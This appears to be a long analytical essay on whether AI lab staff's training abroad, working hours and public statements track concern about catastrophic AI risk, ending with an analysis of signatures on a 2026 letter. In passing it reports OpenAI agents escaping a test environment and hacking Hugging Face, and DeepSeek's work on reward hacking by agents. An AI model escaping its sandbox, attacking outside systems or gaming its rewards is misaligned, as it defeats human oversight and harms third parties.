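In May 2024, Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a framework for handling severe risks. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, where its chief executive, Zhang Peng, earned his degrees, so having leaders trained in China didn't prevent it from signing. Moonshot, whose founder trained in America, did not sign.

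The Cognitive Revolution reports that the Chinese signatories never published their frameworks. Its host's best guess is that companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that issued its own might seem to overstep. If he is right, a returnee who wanted to copy Anthropic's published safety policy would face this obstacle whatever their colleagues believed.

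In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of domestic safety commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and American developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which quotes him, cautions that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain what companies and scientists can do. The signatures are weak evidence about any one lab's staff, because many companies signed the same text and refusing might have been awkward.

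The companies' later conduct doesn't differ clearly by where their leaders studied either. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, DeepSeek had worked on reducing reward hacking by agents, and Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Zhipu and DeepSeek have leaders who studied in China, while Moonshot's founder returned to China after studying abroad. Each measure could also have a commercial motive, so these examples can't show that the companies are equally worried about risk.

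Concordia reported in the same newsletter in May that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier models it tests, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. If returnees were bringing back a particular concern about losing control of AI, it should have had the most effect on this second kind of safety.

### Surveys that divide researchers by region

The surveys that compare regions are old and mostly group people by where they took their first degree. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was 30 years for respondents with first degrees from Asia and 74 for those with first degrees from North America. The median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. So at that time Chinese researchers were less likely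 than Americans to dismiss the danger on the grounds that human-level AI was far away.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey also asked about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median estimate of 10% among respondents whose first degree was from Asia, and 5% among those whose first degree was from North America or Europe. But the Asian group also gave a higher median chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely well, at 15% compared with 10% in the North American group. Both groups gave a median chance of 5% to an extremely bad outcome.

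These results are evidence against the idea that an education in Asia makes researchers complacent. But we can't use them to test the returnee hypothesis, because a first degree from Beijing doesn't show where someone went next. Many of the Asian respondents to the 2017 survey were studying or working elsewhere. Suppose half of the Asian graduates in a survey had moved to the West, and half of the whole group were worried. The worried could make up 70% of those who left and 30% of those who stayed, or the reverse, and the total would be the same. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and many other countries besides China.

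Surveys of students have similar limits. In *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?* (2024 or earlier), 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm and about 7% disagreed. A student could agree and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that respondents who had taken a computer science class on AI (98) were more likely than those who hadn't (175) to agree that extinction risk deserves serious attention. This fits the assumption that people pick up concern at Western universities, but students who already cared about AI had more reason to take the class.

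More recent evidence about China is anecdotal. The professor from China whom Field and colleagues interviewed said people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't believe an intelligence explosion is possible. Several Europeans, particularly in Germany and Britain, expressed similar doubts, and one doctoral student contrasted this view with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". A researcher returning from Munich may therefore have heard much less concern about explosive progress than one returning from San Francisco, so "trained abroad" is too broad a category for this question.

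A useful survey would compare returnees with domestically trained researchers at the same labs, using the same questions for both groups, and record when each person first encountered the safety arguments. No published survey appears to do this.

### Why meeting an argument is not enough

Someone can understand the case for catastrophic risk and reject it, as Yann LeCun did, or hear it at work without absorbing it, as Jacob Coxon said of many people at OpenAI. In a survey reported by RAI UK in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named an existential threat from AI as their greatest worry. The others might still have considered it a real danger, but most of a returnee's former colleagues would have worried more about something else.

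People who seek out arguments about AI risk tend to be more worried to begin with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Beforehand, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, while AI researchers had given 16% in answer to a similar question in 2023. The organisers attribute much of the gap to who chose to attend. A Chinese student at Harvard who never went to such events could return home knowing little more about the debate than a classmate who had stayed in Beijing.

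People can also accept only part of an argument. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI, but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers a loss of control unlikely soon. A lab leader who took that view might fund some alignment research and still see no reason to delay a model.

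A Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety told the host of The Cognitive Revolution that his colleagues didn't exchange estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. He considered *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario about runaway AI, too political. He does safety research but hasn't taken on the habits of the people who first popularized it. Counting papers would therefore overstate how far Chinese researchers share the Bay Area's fears, but they do more work on safety than you would guess from how little they talk about doom.

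Training abroad also makes less difference as more researchers meet safety arguments in China. To use invented numbers, suppose 90% of returnees and 30% of domestically trained researchers have met the main arguments, and a fifth of those who meet them become worried. Then 18% of returnees and 6% of the others worry. If the growth of safety research in China raises exposure among the domestically trained to 80%, the share of them who worry rises to 16%, close to the returnees' 18%. The returnee hypothesis could therefore have been right a few years ago and be mostly wrong now.

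Returnees might be less worried about catastrophe than people who never left, because of who chooses to return. China has few independent nonprofits working on AI safety, so a Chinese researcher in California who wants a career in it has a good reason to stay there. Suppose 30 of 100 Chinese researchers abroad worry about catastrophe, and 10% of the worried and 30% of the others go home. Three of the 24 returnees, or 12.5%, would then be worried. If 15% of domestically trained researchers worry, a lab that hired only returnees would have a slightly smaller share of worried staff than one that hired none, even though going abroad had made people more worried on average.

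Other loyalties can also outweigh what someone learned abroad. Zhu lived in the United States while the debate about AI risk was growing there. As a member of China's top political advisory body, he has since urged the country to give AGI the same importance as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. He told state television that he could never forgive himself if he refused when his country needed him. Zhu might also want careful development, but people working on a programme modelled on the race for the bomb would find it hard to argue for a pause.

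## Long working hours and the time left to weigh risks

Researchers who know the arguments about catastrophic risk still need time to think about them and the energy to object when something looks wrong. People who spend nearly every waking hour on the next model may have neither. xAI is known for long hours, and outsiders often assume that all Chinese labs follow 996, a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. If long hours make people less careful, a speed-first lab could take more risks than a slower one even if their staffs held the same opinions.

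### How long people work

No frontier lab is known to publish its staff's hours, so outsiders have to rely mostly on employees' posts, bosses' statements and interviews with journalists.

Employees' posts are a poor guide to a normal week, because people write about their most extreme days. In November 2025 Parsa Tajik, an xAI employee, wrote on X that he had just left the office after working for 36 hours without sleep. *xAI employee praised by collegues for working 36 hours without sleep* (Thubron) reports that one colleague replied by recommending work-life balance to all of xAI's competitors, and that Musk posted a laughing emoji. Another employee posted about a 19-hour day in March 2026. Former staff, by contrast, described regular 12-hour days and 120-hour weeks. *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* (Curry, 2026) attributes xAI's turnover partly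 to extremely heavy workloads.

Bosses' statements show the hours they want, which may differ from the hours their staff work. Cognition, a startup that makes AI coding tools, bought its rival Windsurf in July 2025 and told the staff it expected six-day, 80-hour weeks, according to Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025). That averages more than 13 hours per working day. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote in a post quoted by Entrepreneur that many of the staff "literally live where we work", and that the company is upfront about this when hiring.

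Some American startups ask candidates whether they would work a 72-hour week and hire only those who say yes, according to bGlobal's *996*, a Bulgarian article based on BBC reporting. One of them, Browser-Use, had seven employees, and its founder told the BBC that anyone who wanted a 40-hour week should look elsewhere. Rilla, another AI startup, claimed that nearly all of its 80 employees worked 996, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley job that demands three years of 24/7 hustle* described employers in technology and beyond as "radically candid" about the hours they wanted.

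None of these startups is a frontier lab, and founders may exaggerate to impress investors. At Google, which does train frontier models, co-founder Sergey Brin told Gemini staff in February 2025 that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. That was a recommendation, so it doesn't show how many people worked those hours.

Interviews suggest that very long weeks are common at the leading American labs, including Anthropic, which brands itself on safety. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported that top researchers and executives regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. It opened with Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who no longer had time for social media. A former OpenAI employee told the BBC that they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks. TechSpot's summary of the BBC's interviews, *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic,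 and Meta say AI is making their jobs*, reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long pushes of more than 90 hours a week.

These figures are probably too high. Journalists look for people with striking schedules, and people who report very long weeks tend to overestimate their hours, as *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (Robinson et al., 2011) found by comparing such estimates with time diaries. But even if the true figures are a fifth lower, the gap between xAI and Anthropic is much less clear than their reputations suggest.

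*Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* uses corporate card spending as a rough measure of weekend work. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, looked at what share of San Francisco companies' restaurant and delivery purchases fell in each hour of the week. The share from noon to midnight on Saturdays was clearly higher between January and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. He found no such rise in earlier years. New York's increase was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., which looks more like late dinners than an extra working day.

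Kharazian's data show when people bought food, not how long they worked. The rise also appeared across industries, so it can't be attributed to AI labs. According to Quartz, he also linked the trend to companies calling staff back to the office. Some Saturday work may therefore have moved from homes to offices without increasing.

Researchers can also estimate working hours from the times at which programmers submit code. *Understanding the Working Time of Developers in IT Companies in China and the United States* (2021), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, used this method and found that developers at the Chinese companies were more likely to work overtime. But the study relied on public code from before the current AI race. The leading American labs keep most of their code private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the study there.

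### What Chinese law says about 996

China has limited overtime since 1995, when the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Labor Law of the People's Republic of China* (1994) took effect, although many articles claim that the country outlawed 996 in 2021. According to a guide from the People's Government of Hunan Province, employers may add up to three hours of overtime a day in special circumstances, and no more than 36 hours a month. They must consult the employee and the union, and pay at least one and a half times the normal wage.

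A 996 schedule comes to 72 hours a week, 32 more than China's standard 40-hour week. This adds up to about 139 hours of overtime a month, nearly four times the legal limit. Even if an employer gives two hours of breaks each day, the overtime is still about 87 hours a month.

In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry called 996 a serious violation of the law (Caixin, *It’s Illegal to Make Employees Work 12 Hours a Day*, 2021) and published ten example cases about overtime. In one, a courier firm dismissed an employee who refused to work the 996 schedule written into its rules. An arbitration commission found the schedule unlawful, Coco Feng reported in the South China Morning Post. In another, a court held that a media company and the contractor that had hired a worker were jointly responsible for compensating his family (Chappell, 2021).

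The cases often called a court ruling against 996 are edited summaries that lower courts must consult but don't have to follow, as Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) explains. They show employers and judges how to apply existing law, and the article describes them as unlikely to end overwork.

In 2019 Chinese developers organised an online protest called 996.ICU, a joke that people who work 996 end up in intensive care. ByteDance formally ended its weekend overtime policy on 1 August 2021, according to Kekenet's *最高法、人社部明确 "996"工作制严重违法!* (2021).

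The current working hours of Chinese AI staff are harder to establish. iTiger's *AI Division Staff Begin Post-Holiday Breaks After Intensive Spring Festival Campaigns* reports that large technology companies urgently called employees back during the 2025 holiday, after DeepSeek released R1. That suggests heavy overtime in an emergency, but it isn't evidence of a permanent 72-hour week at Alibaba or ByteDance.

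*AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, in The Asia Business Daily, notes that US federal law doesn't limit weekly working hours for anyone aged 16 or over. A startup in San Francisco can therefore openly advertise a schedule that would be illegal in Beijing.

### DeepSeek's shorter days

DeepSeek is the main exception to 996 among Chinese labs. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a talk that leaked in 2026, "We generally don't work overtime." *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) quotes two reasons, that research needs a relaxed environment and that DeepSeek attempts very few things at once. Liang also said he hoped that assigned work would take no more than half of employees' time and that they could do what they liked with the rest.

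Royle describes the talk as a discussion with staff, but the transcript circulated by Gelonghui begins with Liang welcoming investors, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also treats it as an address to them. Gelonghui cautions that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. If it is genuine, the claim is somewhat more credible because Liang made it to investors. They often like to hear how hard a team works, so he had little to gain from falsely describing his team as relaxed, except perhaps a reputation that would help him recruit.

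Feng reports that DeepSeek doesn't make staff clock in either, partly because Liang thinks that people can rarely do high-quality work for more than six to eight hours a day, and that tired people make bad decisions that waste computing power.

This argument is stronger at an AI lab than at most software companies because researchers control more expensive equipment. Suppose, with invented prices, that a training run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. If a tired researcher starts the run with the wrong settings and nobody notices for three days, the mistake costs $1.44 million. Four extra hours from a researcher paid $200 an hour are worth $800. The overtime would have to produce very valuable work or prevent other large losses to justify even a small increase in the chance of such a mistake.

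Two accounts of DeepSeek's actual working hours conflict, and neither is a strong source. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of an article it doesn't name, says most staff leave the office between 6 and 7 p.m. and contrasts this with 70 to 80 hours a week at Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance. *The Lights Never Dim* (2026), which describes DeepSeek as on a "war footing", reports rows of young engineers still at work in its Beijing office at 2 a.m.

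Both could be partly true. A company without fixed hours lets people go home at six or work into the night, and some young researchers would choose to stay late before a release. Because staff don't clock in, DeepSeek may not have exact records of their hours. The firmest conclusion is that Liang doesn't demand overtime, and journalists who have covered the company in detail mostly support this.

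### Who accepts long hours, and what they have time for

Long hours could affect how cautious a lab is by changing who works there. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told the BBC that a 996 schedule may put off people with families and older, experienced workers. It may also put off people who doubt that AI should be developed this fast, since they have less reason to give up their weekends for it.

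Cognition's buyout shows how an employer can do this deliberately. Mascarenhas and Huang reported in *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff* that it offered the roughly 200 people it had acquired nine months' salary to leave. Musk had offered Twitter's staff three months. A larger payment should persuade more of the mildly reluctant to go, leaving a keener staff. According to GTMBA's *Why I’m Staying at Cognition*, one employee who stayed got shocked texts from people outside the company but was not particularly surprised by the company's message.

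However, people can be keen on their work and still doubt that it is safe. By the earlier arithmetic, selecting for stamina changes the mix of views on risk only if people with more stamina tend to hold different views on it, and no survey seems to have tested this at AI labs. Even the people Das describes might not be the most cautious. A parent with a mortgage might worry more about the future, or more about losing the job.

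The other mechanism is a lack of time. Of the 168 hours in a week, someone who sleeps eight hours a night and spends three hours a day on meals, washing and travel has 91 left. A 40-hour job leaves 51 of those free, a 72-hour job leaves 19, and a 90-hour job leaves one. A researcher working 90 hours a week can read about risk, talk to critics outside the company or draft a careful objection only at work or by giving up sleep.

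Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the intense work culture, and said that many of their staff choose it because they want to do the work. VietTimes' *Ảnh hưởng của mô hình "996" đến nhân viên ngành AI* reports that he listed its downsides as lost time with family, poor health and a narrower view of the outside world. A narrower view could greatly affect how staff weigh risks, because colleagues who work on the same model to the same deadlines may also share the same assumptions.

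People who work long hours can still have doubts. *Des journées de 12 heures*, a French account of reporting by The Guardian, describes people in San Francisco who work intensely on AI while wondering whether it is good for the world. Job security, as well as tiredness, could affect whether they act on such doubts. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to the BBC also described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. A Meta employee who had little choice about moving to an AI team might keep quiet because refusing means leaving. Shorter hours would do little to encourage objections in either case.

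The theory doesn't fit the labs well. Anthropic's staff work some of the longest reported hours and discuss extinction more than staff at any other lab, while DeepSeek has the shortest reported hours and its researchers say little about catastrophe. Anthropic also employs some people to study risk, so a 90-hour week there may include a lot of thought about danger. If long hours matter, they probably affect what people notice and how well they make decisions more than their general beliefs about AI.

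### Research on tired and hurried people

The organisational psychologist Michael Leiter told SHRM, an association of personnel managers, that people on a 996 schedule would become chronically tired, less creative and less precise. This is his opinion, but studies in other fields have measured similar effects.

*The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2015) analysed the output of British munitions workers, most of them women, during the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and a 70-hour week produced little more than a 56-hour one.

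This supports Liang's doubts about overtime, but it applies only loosely to research. A munitions worker repeated the same task, and investigators could count what she made. A researcher may have an idea in the shower, or spend part of a 12-hour day waiting for an experiment to finish. The study also measured quantity, so it doesn't show how well anyone judged a danger.

Experiments on sleep loss are more relevant to judgement. For *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997), Dawson and Reid tested the hand-eye coordination of 40 people, both while keeping them awake and after giving them alcohol. After 17 hours awake, people did as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and after 24 hours as badly as with about 0.1%, which is above the usual American limit for driving. A 36-hour shift is 12 hours longer still. Steering a cursor isn't much like reviewing a safety test, but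 impairment similar to drunkenness would be a concern in either task.

Shorter losses of sleep also add up. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) limited people to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. Those allowed six hours or less eventually did as badly on tests of attention and memory as people who had stayed awake for up to two nights, but were largely unaware of their impairment. The finding probably applies to AI researchers as well, but only if long hours cut into their sleep. A 72-hour week needn't do that, though a 100-hour week almost certainly does.

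Hospitals offer the best trials of long working hours, because junior doctors work long shifts and make decisions that can kill people. For *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (2004), Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned first-year doctors at a Boston hospital to a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, or to a shorter one. Doctors on the traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors, and more than five times as many serious diagnostic errors.

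Larger trials found no such harm. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria et al., 2016) randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to either the standard limits on shifts or looser ones. Among about 139,000 patients, 9.1% of those treated under the looser rules died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% under the standard ones. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber et al., 2019) compared similar rules at 63 internal medicine training programmes and found that flexible shifts did not increase deaths by more than a small margin set in advance.

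*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan et al., 2020) reports a trial in which serious errors rose rather than fell, from 79 to 97 per 1,000 patient-days, when six children's intensive care units removed 24-hour shifts. But the doctors on shorter shifts also had more patients each, and the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. An AI lab that shortened its hours without hiring more people or dropping projects might have the same problem.

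The 2016 and 2019 trials compared ways of arranging long hours, and both groups had an average limit of 80 hours a week, so the trials don't show that 100-hour weeks are safe. Hospitals also have senior doctors, nurses and checklists to catch a junior doctor's mistakes. Strong reviews before release might protect a lab in the same way, but telling all staff that safety is part of their job would not if nobody has time to check it.

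Haste can have a separate effect, making people less likely to help others. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent 40 seminary students to give a talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had been told they had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late.

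Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. They helped more often than the rest, 53% against 29%, but the sample was so small that this difference could easily have been chance. Being in a hurry had a clearer effect, making students less likely to help. By analogy, a researcher who cares about preventing catastrophe might still fail to investigate a worrying test result the night before a launch.

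The analogy is limited because the sample was tiny and the students had only minutes to react to a stranger, while lab staff can return to a colleague's concern the next day. The experiment also tested the effect of being in a hurry, which is different from working long hours. Someone at DeepSeek with a short day and a tight deadline could be in more of a hurry than an Anthropic researcher who spends 12 hours on an open-ended problem.

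The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Both tiredness and haste were involved. Before the launch, managers held a crucial evening meeting about whether cold weather would weaken the seals in the rocket boosters. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some key managers had slept less than two hours the night before the meeting and had been on duty since about 1 a.m. It warned that such hours put critical decisions at risk.

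It also described an earlier mistake that is easier to attribute to fatigue. Three weeks before, operators near the end of a 12-hour night shift had accidentally drained about 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from another shuttle's fuel system, and the launch stopped 31 seconds before liftoff.

NASA is a closer comparison to a frontier lab than a munitions factory or a hospital is, because its managers had to decide under schedule pressure whether to go ahead with a complicated system. But Challenger is a single case, and well-rested managers might have made the same choice. The engineers who built the boosters argued against the launch for hours that evening, and their managers overruled them. So Challenger is only weak evidence that tired people fail to object, though it better supports the idea that tired people with authority may not listen.

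### The case for intense teams

People who defend long hours argue that the hours make a team better at its work, including finding faults. Wu wrote that Cognition does some of its best work late at night. Colleagues who spend all day together can ask each other questions right away, and someone who has watched a training run from the start may recognise a strange result that a newcomer would miss. Hospitals similarly defend long shifts because information about a patient can be lost at every handover.

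Speed can also make research safer if people use the time to test models. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes Batson telling the Wall Street Journal that his colleagues were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". If rivals won't slow down, a safety team that works 40 hours a week may finish its tests after the model is already in use, and testing by tired staff is probably better than no testing before release.

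This defence is convincing for faults that a team is already looking for. It is less convincing for deciding whether to build the model at all, because more time with the same colleagues won't necessarily bring in anyone who disagrees. It also depends on people being alert enough to recognise the strange result. A lab could keep most of the benefit by having rested people take turns, as hospitals do, but it would need more staff who understand the system.

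No published study appears to have tested whether long hours make AI researchers less careful or less willing to object. A lab could use its own records of code submissions, failed training runs, safety reviews and internal complaints to check whether errors rise and objections fall during its 90-hour sprints. But sprints coincide with launches, when there is more to go wrong and more to object to, so randomly giving some teams a few days off before a safety review would be a better test.

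## What staff at each lab have said about AI risk

More than a thousand lab employees signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Even researchers who work 90 hours a week have time to sign a letter, so the signatures allow a more direct comparison between labs than resignations and interviews do. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades also allow a comparison, though they measure what companies do more than what their staff think.

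### What the letter asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They thought society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

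The AI staff who signed a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Two former OpenAI employees co-founded Guidelight, WIRED reports. Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

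The list had 1,134 signatures on the first evening and 1,224 a day later. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* put the total above 1,290 and named Ilya Sutskever, the founder of Safe Superintelligence, among the signatories. Dario Amodei signed with four of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Signatories from Google included DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment.

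Meta's most senior signatories were Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research. Zhao wrote that progress might be too fast for society and that the labs were very close to building AI that outperforms the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Song was more guarded, calling deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and saying it might never be necessary, but she thought it would be too late to invent the tools for it in the middle of a crisis.

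Zhao had joined Meta from OpenAI a year earlier, and Song, a co-founder of Virtue AI, had joined only in June, so their signatures are better evidence about Meta's recent hires than about its longer-serving staff.

### Signatures by employer

There are two counts of the signatures, both from 28 July. One comes from a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list. The other is by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who divided each company's count by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn that day. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces his figures.

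| Employer | Copy of the list | Trask's count | LinkedIn headcount | Trask's count ÷ headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | None | None | Unknown |
| All other companies | 18 | None | None | Unknown |
| xAI or SpaceX | 0 | None | None | 0% |
| Chinese companies | 0 | None | None | 0% |

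Trask searched the web page for each company's name, so he may have counted a few people twice whose job titles repeat it. Using the copied list instead gives similar figures of 9.6% for Anthropic, 3.2% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google.

The headcounts are a bigger problem. Fortune put Anthropic's staff at more than 2,500, less than half of LinkedIn's figure, and dividing by 2,500 would raise its signing rate to about 22%. Google's headcount seems to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories included people from Google Cloud and other parts of Google, so DeepMind's rate was probably below 1.9%. Both corrections would widen the gap between Anthropic and Google, so the ranking is fairly reliable even if the percentages aren't.

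There is no comparable headcount for Meta's AI staff. Meta's 62 signatures would match Google's rate if its AI staff numbered about 3,300, and Anthropic's rate if they numbered about 630. But some of the 62 signers worked elsewhere in Meta, including a network engineer and a programmer in its virtual reality division. The signers were a small fraction of 1% of the whole company, which employs tens of thousands of people.

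Judging by their job titles, about a third of the roughly 50 Meta employees who signed by name worked on safety, security, risk or model testing. Meta's signatures therefore show that it employs specialists who worry about where AI is heading, but they are weaker evidence of what the engineers who build its products think. At Anthropic, recruiters and salespeople signed as well as researchers, as one might expect of a company that holds a culture interview for every role. However, a recruiter and several salespeople at OpenAI also signed.

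### Why signing rates are weak evidence of belief

The signing rate is only a minimum estimate of support for the letter. By Trask's figures, at least a tenth of Anthropic's staff and a fiftieth of Google's backed it, but the true share at either company could be 80%, because nobody knows why the others didn't sign.

Many staff who didn't sign may not have had the chance before Trask counted. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees were circulating the petition before it became public, and Trask made his count the day it became public. Suppose 60% of the staff at each of two labs agree with a letter, and a third of those who agree will sign if a colleague shows it to them. If the letter reaches half the staff at the first lab and a tenth at the second, 10% of the first lab's staff will sign and 2% of the second's. The gap between Anthropic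 and Google is about that size, so it could arise even if staff at both labs were equally likely to agree with the petition.

The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people. In Trask's count, the overall signing rate across the three companies was 4%, and Mowshowitz notes that the rate was far higher among the best-known researchers.

Staff could sign the petition most easily where their employer approved of it. Anthropic supported it publicly, and its staff could see that the chief executive had signed. OpenAI wrote that the world might one day need to pace AI progress, in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society". The signing rate was highest at Anthropic, followed by OpenAI and then Google, the same order as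 the companies' support for the petition. The rates could therefore reflect what staff thought their bosses wanted to hear.

The comments that signatories left on the website fit this explanation. At least 12 of Meta's 62 signatories (about one in five) left one, compared with at most one in 20 at Anthropic. Perhaps signing took more conviction at Meta, so those who signed had more to say. The difference may also be because many of Meta's signatories were safety specialists, who had probably thought about the subject for longer.

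At xAI, signing would have been riskier. SpaceX had dismissed employees over an open letter in 2022, and Guidelight and Encode were already public critics of xAI. WIRED reported that both had signed a letter about SpaceX's planned share sale, arguing that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the company. An xAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have joined a campaign run by those critics. The organisers let people withhold their names, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories did so, but they were still listed under their employer's name. If only one person had signed as "Anonymous, xAI", the company might have tried to find out who it was.

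The absence of xAI staff is probably not due to chance, but it may not reflect what they believed either. Suppose, for illustration, that xAI had 1,000 eligible employees and each independently had Google's 1.9% probability of signing. The chance of no signatures would then be less than one in 100 million. But people don't make such decisions independently. If nobody passed the letter around at xAI, or everyone expected Musk to be furious, nobody would have signed, whatever they believed. Two months later, Musk agreed with Amodei's call for pacing, so an employee who feared his reaction to the letter's content might have misjudged him.

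Some worried people may also have left before July. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of the researchers and engineers who left xAI after the merger. Any of them who signed would have counted towards their new employer's total.

The lack of Chinese signatories is even weaker evidence. The letter asked the US government to organise an international effort while that government was restricting sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. A researcher at Alibaba or DeepSeek who wanted a slowdown had little reason to ask Washington for it, and could have got into trouble at home for asking. It is also not known whether anyone showed the letter to staff at a Chinese lab. One anonymous signatory worked at Mistral, a French lab, so the list was not limited to American companies.

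### What the signatories disagreed about

Mowshowitz thinks the organisers worded the letter to attract as many signatories as possible. It calls for preparation instead of action, avoids the word "pause", and doesn't spell out the danger of extinction. This was good politics, but it makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes, since the letter could appeal both to people who expect catastrophe and to people who merely think it sensible to have a plan.

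Anthropic employees have published conflicting views on AI risk. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in operations, called building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield wrote that he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. They disagreed even though Anthropic had presumably interviewed both of them about its mission.

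Meta's signatories were just as divided. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a platform for safety tests, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and said facing one that had gone rogue would be like playing chess against a superintelligence, where "you will just lose." Nate Kratzer, a data scientist, thought good outcomes were most likely but wanted safeguards in case he was wrong. These four people disagreed at least as much within each company as between the two. They all chose to comment, so their views can't establish how common each position is.

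Signatories also wanted different remedies:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Danny Sawyer of Google warned that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted labs to move more of their effort into safety, without reducing the pace of research and development.
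- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "a bit of a conflicted" one, because he distrusted governments with technology this powerful.
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a pause would put AI in a few hands. Zuckerberg has the same fear, although he rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

Dylan Moore of OpenAI and Michael Thiessen of Google also disagreed about China. Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Thiessen wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that Americans should work with it.

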